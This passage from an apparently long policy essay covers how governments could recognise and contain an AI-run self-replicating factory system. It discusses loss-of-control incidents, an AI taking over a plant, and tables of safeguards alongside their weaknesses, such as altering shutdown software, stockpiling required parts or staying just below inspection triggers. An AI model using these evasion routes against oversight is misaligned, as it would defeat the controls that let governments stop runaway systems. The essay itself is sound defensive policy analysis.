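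The government might also need the builder's advice. Participants in RAND's exercise noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that officials would depend on network owners to learn what a rogue AI was doing. If the owner was also the builder, officials would be asking an interested party whether its project was safe. Officials who relied on AI models for analysis could have the same problem, especially if one of those models also ran the factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how people might hand over one function after another to more capable AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they had little control left.

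Governments sometimes act against a technology even when they depend on it. The US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 while the country was competing with China over AI. But that order lasted only 18 days, and officials could reverse it with another letter if it proved wrong or too expensive. A self-replicating system would have to stay shut down, and the cost would grow for as long as other countries built their own.

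### What a foreign government could do

A foreign government gets none of the jobs or tax revenue, so it may see the danger sooner. But it has fewer ways to respond. It can negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, and the builder may have done nothing to justify sanctions or an attack. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, which does not include building factories at home. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others through economic growth alone. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if seizing resources in space clearly broke international law.

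Governments may have little time between the first alarm and defeat. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy that doubled every year would take about a year to grow from the same size as a slow-growing rival to twice its size.

Sanctions could work if the builder still needed imported parts and most suppliers joined in. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Persuading countries to join an embargo would get harder over time, because the builder could offer each of them weapons or cheap machinery to stay out.

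Talks are safer than an attack but usually slow. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later. After Iran's Natanz plant became publicly known in August 2002, the UN Security Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions, and Iran did not agree to long-term limits until July 2015. Over the same period, a project that doubled in size every year after its discovery would have reached 20 times its initial size by the first sanctions and more than 7,000 times by the 2015 agreement.

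## What preparation would improve the odds?

Governments could prepare before a crisis to recognise a self-replicating industrial system sooner, decide sooner how to respond, slow its growth, or stop it even after it has grown larger.

| Aim | Example of preparation | Who would run it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recognition | Yearly reports from highly automated plants | Industry ministry or statistics office | Secret builders send no reports |
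| Faster decision | Agreed triggers, ready legal powers, rehearsals | Emergency and security agencies | Officials ignore the trigger |
| Slower growth | Licences that limit expansion; quotas on imported parts | Regulators and exporting countries | Builders move to a permissive country |
| Higher stopping limit | Required outside parts; remote shut-off | Regulators and utilities | The builder replaces the part or removes the switch |

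A licensed company would probably obey such rules, but the other three kinds of builder would ignore most of them. Measures that work without the builder's consent are therefore worth much more.

### Reports and registers

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed making companies license or report automated industrial capacity as such. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for something similar in AI. It asks policymakers to urgently find out how far AI companies have automated their own research, but such an inquiry would not cover robot factories.

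China's new register of humanoid robots comes closest. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that every humanoid is to have a 29-digit identity code. The code identifies the country, manufacturer, model and individual machine, according to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, and more than 28,000 robots already have one. The register's platform can also record what work a robot does and live readings such as joint wear. The register may be less complete than these reports suggest, since eWeek's *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* says that Hubei province will start official numbering only after national standards are published. The United States and the European Union have no such register, according to Mondo's *Kina uvodi JMBG humanoidnim robotima*.

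A register of humanoids would miss most of the machines in a self-replicating system. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to include robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. Even a register of all robots would leave gaps. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in its *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* that the robotics industry's usual definition excludes drones and autonomous cars. A secret builder would also have no reason to number the robots it made itself, which are the ones a government would most need to count.

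A more useful question for each plant is how much of its new machinery it made itself. Zaccone and colleagues divide the number of humanoids that robot-run production adds by the number that human-run industry adds. While this ratio is below one, most new robots come from human-run industry. A government could calculate a similar ratio for a single company and require a report well before it reaches one. A company that installed 100 new machines in a year, having made 20 and bought 80, would have a ratio of 0.25. Inspectors could check the 80 against suppliers' invoices. The company could lower its ratio by buying a lot of cheap machines, so the rule would have to count value or weight as well as number.

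New trade rules will also produce some relevant records. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need licences for large legged and wheeled robots, robot joints and some robot software, according to Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). Chinese officials will therefore learn which foreign customers are buying these joints. But the American restrictions on foreign-made humanoids, described in AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026), may push American builders towards domestic suppliers, whose sales leave no customs record.

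### Methods designed for data centres

Researchers have planned in much more detail how countries could check each other's use of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence on its own so that a cheat would have to defeat several. Together, the layers must show that declared chips are being used as their owner claims and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. The right-hand column of the table lists a possible equivalent of each layer for a robot factory.

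| Layer | In a data centre | In a robot factory |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run | Machine tools log what they make |
| Network taps | Devices check the data passing between chips | Scales and scanners check goods at the gate |
| Analog sensors | Power readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Meters show whether the declared products account for all the power and materials |
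| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few staff to report them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Few staff to question |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | The same methods, with fewer people to recruit |

Weighing what enters and leaves a declared factory could work well for detecting whether it is expanding. Suppose inspectors record 3,000 tonnes of steel and parts going in over a year, and 1,000 tonnes of pumps and 500 tonnes of scrap coming out. The other 1,500 tonnes must still be on site. If it is not in the warehouse, the factory has probably turned it into machinery or buildings. A colony that digs its own ore would bring much less through the gate, so inspectors would have to measure the mining pits instead.

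Data centres and factories also differ in which methods are ready to use. In data centres, methods that rely on staff need little preparation, but those that rely on chips and sensors need years of development to keep a determined state from getting around them. In factories, the measuring equipment, such as scales and power meters, already exists.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists a wider range of methods. Most are not ready, but physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if countries let them in, and they could do the same with machine tools. These measures would help with a licensed company or a state that had agreed to inspections, but not with an undeclared site.

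Another method in the catalogue limits how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so they can answer users' questions but cannot take part in a large training run. The nearest equivalent for a factory is a quota on imported parts that covers repairs but not expansion. Suppose each of the hypothetical 1,000-tonne plants needs 5 tonnes of imports a year for repairs, and each new plant needs 50 tonnes. An owner who skipped repairs for a year could use the quota to add one plant for every ten already running, so the quota would greatly slow growth but not stop it.

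Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to break international agreements, including any that restricted self-replicating factories. The catalogue estimates that this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years' work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. If the training worked, a secret group could not easily use such an AI to run its factories. This training would help least against an AI system acting without authority, since that system's training has probably already failed.

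### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) combines many of these methods in a full draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

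Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small clusters outside the system would be of little use for a forbidden project. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards, halt production wherever they could not track it, and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

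If members had evidence of a hidden site, the treaty's executive council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year to each country. Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb AI hardware, and the others would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

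The inspection rules have a serious weakness, because the council would act only by consensus and its first members, the United States and China, could each veto inspections of their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would still have to rely on its own spies and satellites to find out what was inside the building.

The treaty would help only indirectly against a self-replicating industrial system. If the system needed 10,000 H100-equivalents to run its robots, the cluster would be 625 times the size allowed outside a declared site. But members could still use existing AI models, so a factory that ran on one of those models and trained no new ones would break no treaty rule, however fast it grew.

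### Why factories are harder to control

Extending the treaty to factories would be harder than adding robots to a list of controlled goods. A few companies make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, whereas about 140 firms in China alone hope to build humanoid robots, according to Biometric Update. Because robots and cars use similar parts, controls strict enough to keep those parts from a secret builder would probably disrupt the car industry.

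AI chips also can't make other AI chips, so a register that recorded each one as it left the factory would stay fairly accurate if nobody smuggled any. Machine tools can make parts for more machine tools, so a register of those would be least accurate inside the self-replicating system that governments were looking for.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that they focus mostly on policing declared sites. They give less attention to keeping new chips from reaching undeclared sites and to finding sites that are already hidden. As sites shrink, finding hidden ones becomes impractical first, while tracking new chips stays dependable. But for robots, tracking new machines might be almost as hard as finding hidden factories.

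The limits would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an AI to a given ability by a factor of three each year. If the computing needed to run a factory fell as fast, a job that now takes 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 370 after three years, and a building housing a cluster that small looks like any other commercial building from outside. Such progress in algorithms is one reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware. A factory treaty might have to restrict research too, on the parts that are hardest for a self-replicating system to make, which would affect a lot of ordinary engineering.

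### Deciding in advance

Governments have not even agreed on what they would do if an AI escaped human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, and protected channels for employees who want to report a danger. It also suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

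Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A growing set of factories would give it such resources. Emergency plans therefore need to cover mines, power supplies and machine shops as well as computers.

A plan for factories could specify what would trigger each response. For example, inspectors would visit if a plant doubled its machinery twice in two years without a matching rise in sales, and the utility would disconnect the site if the owner refused to let the inspectors in. Legislators would have to approve these powers beforehand, and the agencies and utilities would have to rehearse using them.

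Such plans would matter most for projects that double every few months. In the earlier example, a four-month doubling time left a slow government only four months to spare. If agreed triggers cut the time to decide and act from two years to six months, that government would have 22 months to spare.

The draft treaty sets much shorter deadlines. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Temporary powers like these would let officials freeze a factory's expansion while they debated what it was.

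Officials can ignore a trigger, as Brazilian officials did with most deforestation alerts, and a builder that knows the threshold can stay just below it. A secret threshold would be harder to evade, but it would also be easier for officials to drop quietly under political pressure.

### Machines designed not to spread

The safety rules written for replicators come from nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, helped draft voluntary guidelines in 1999 and 2000, as did Freitas and Merkle. The guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also suggest several safeguards that engineers could adapt for factories.

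| Safeguard | How it would work in a factory | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required "vitamin" part | Every new plant needs a component that only outsiders make | The builder learns to make it or stockpiles it |
| Broadcast instructions | A central station sends each step, and the machines stop without it | Whoever takes over the station controls every machine |
| Termination date | Machines stop on a set date unless a regulator renews them | The builder alters the software |
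| Encrypted design | A copying error scrambles the plans, so faulty copies can't spread | The builder has the key |
| Audit trail | Every copy leaves a record | The builder falsifies or deletes it |

The ban on copying in the open environment is hard to apply to heavy industry because mines can't operate inside a laboratory. The closest equivalent would be to allow copying only on licensed sites that depend on an outside power supply. That would rule out a solar-powered desert colony like the one Lackner and Wendt described.

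Small differences in design could decide whether such limits work. Suppose each plant builds one copy a year and shuts down permanently after three years. The number of plants would still grow 1.84-fold each year, so the doubling time would rise only from 12 months to about 14. If every plant and all its descendants shared one expiry date, the whole project would stop on that day unless the regulator extended the date. A limit on doublings could also work. If every plant stopped copying after the fifth doubling, one seed could produce at most 32 plants, half the number that the host government in the earlier example could halt.

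Requiring outside parts and setting shared expiry dates could also raise the stopping limit, because officials would not have to reach every site. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version for AI chips, in which the United States and China would each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's clusters. A similar switch in robots might stop thousands of plants at once, but a hacker or a hostile government could use it to shut down a country's industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends caution with any monitoring device that can also enforce rules. One precaution it suggests is requiring several parties to approve the device's use.

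A hostile builder would leave the safeguards out, and a careless one might not bother with them. Freitas and Merkle accept that safe designs do not prevent somebody from building dangerous ones. They would ban the most dangerous replicators, regulate safer ones according to their risk, watch for violations and prepare defences. They reject a ban on the whole technology because they expect it would fail and would hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued that a nanotechnological defence against replicators seemed too dangerous to deploy. Governments could face a similar problem if they tried to counter self-replicating factories by building a faster-growing system of their own.

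The rules would still be useful if only honest builders followed them. An AI that took over a compliant plant would at first depend on outside parts, and would need time to end that dependence. A plant without the required safeguards would be illegal, so police would have grounds to search it long before it harmed anyone.

Companies might fairly easily accept a requirement that a part come from outside the system, since the last few per cent of closure costs the most to achieve. Legislators may be harder to interest. In 2003 a bill in the US House of Representatives called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating machines, according to Freitas and Merkle. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

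### What monitoring would cost

False alarms could use up most of the inspectors' time. If a country has 100,000 sizeable factories and a screening method wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to visit. Visiting them all would take 50 years at the draft treaty's limit of 20 visits a year. A national agency could work much faster, but each visit would interrupt production and might expose trade secrets. Companies would worry even more about visits from foreign inspectors.

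Surveillance would have to cover many more people than under the AI proposals. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Far more people know how to build machine tools, furnaces and motors. Watching all of them would be expensive and oppressive, and a secret group might need only a few dozen of them.

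Slower growth also means fewer useful goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The machines that worry governments could produce much of that output. If a three-month inspection after every doubling lengthened a company's doubling time from 12 months to 15, its capacity after five years would be half what it would have been without inspections. A tenfold expansion would take about ten months longer. That seems a modest delay if the inspections work, but the company's unlicensed rivals would avoid it.

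Large plants are the better place to start, because reports, gate scales and emergency rehearsals would affect a limited number of companies. The information collected would also help with planning power grids, even if nobody ever built a self-replicating system. Searching for small secret builders would intrude on many more people and find fewer real cases, so it is easier to justify in response to a specific tip.

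Monitoring could also give too much power to whoever runs it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists centralised power among the possible harms of verification and proposes limiting checks to large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their proposed treaty, such as the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could develop superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

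That comparison is less reassuring for factories. A register of every robot's location and activity would help a government find an illegal project, but it would also help the government seize the robots. If officials decided that only the state could safely run highly automated industry, they would eliminate the licensed company as a possible builder but create a state project that other governments would find much harder to inspect or stop.
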